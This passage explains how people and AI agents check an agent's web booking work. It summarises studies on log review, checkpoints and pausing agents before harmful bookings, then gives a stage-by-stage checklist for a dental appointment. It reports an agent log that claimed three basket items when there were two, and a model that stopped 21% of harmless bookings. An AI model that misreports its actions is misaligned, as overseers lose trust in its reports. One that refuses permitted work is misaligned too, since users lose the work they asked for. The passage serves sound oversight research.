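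People also miss errors when they review finished work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), one participant read in an agent's log that it had put three items in a basket and believed it, although the basket held two. A redesigned review screen raised accuracy from 73% to 77% among 12 people, which is too small a difference to mean much. But when participants wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the new screen (4.8 out of 7 on average) than with the old one (3.6).

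Earlier checkpoints can make mistakes quicker to fix. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirming at intervals took 13.5% less time than confirming only at the end, because discovering a mistake late meant redoing more of the work. Four fifths of the participants preferred confirming at intervals. These figures don't show whether people caught more of the mistakes.

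Asking an agent to reconsider helps only a little. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents bookings that were harmful only because of a fact on another page, such as a 40 °C hot tub for a pregnant client who had been advised to avoid water above 38 °C. Pausing a DeepSeek model on the review page and asking whether the booking should go ahead reduced harmful bookings by 5.3 percentage points without extended reasoning and by 11.5 with it. The model said to stop in 29% to 45% of harmful cases when the fact was on the site's own record, but in only 2% to 14% when it had read the fact earlier in an email. Claude Opus 5.5 made no harmful bookings in the main test, even at low effort, but it also stopped without completing 21% of the harmless ones.

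### One booking, checked at every stage

For the dental appointment on Monday 14 December, an agent could make these checks:

| Stage | Check | Error it would catch | Error it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Read the field back | The text went into another field | The agent copied the wrong person's name |
| Date | Read the field after the calendar closes | The calendar closed without saving a date | The agent misread the day in the request |
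| Appointment type | Look at the selected option | "Choose a type" is still selected | "Check-up" is a poor match for what the patient needs |
| Consent | Compare the box before and after the click | A second click unticked it | The box also signs the patient up for marketing |
| Approval | Show the user every value and extra | A wrong day, if the user reads carefully | The 14th fills up a moment later |
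| Submission | Wait for the reply and look for errors | The site rejected a field | A success message appears but the site stored nothing |
| Saved record | Open the appointment list afresh | The booking is missing or duplicated | The site added a subscription elsewhere in the account |

If nothing visible happens after the agent presses "Book appointment", it should wait a second and look again before pressing the button a second time, as the checking rules in *VLAA-GUI* instruct. It should also open the appointment list before trying again, in case the first attempt worked.

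Adding checks helps less when the same mistake can get past all of them. If three independent checks each missed an error 20% of the time, all three would miss it in $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$ of cases. But if the agent misreads the 14th as the 15th at the start and then checks the field, the receipt and the saved record against the 15th, all three will match. To catch the error, the agent has to compare the saved record with the user's original message, or the user has to notice the wrong day on the approval screen.
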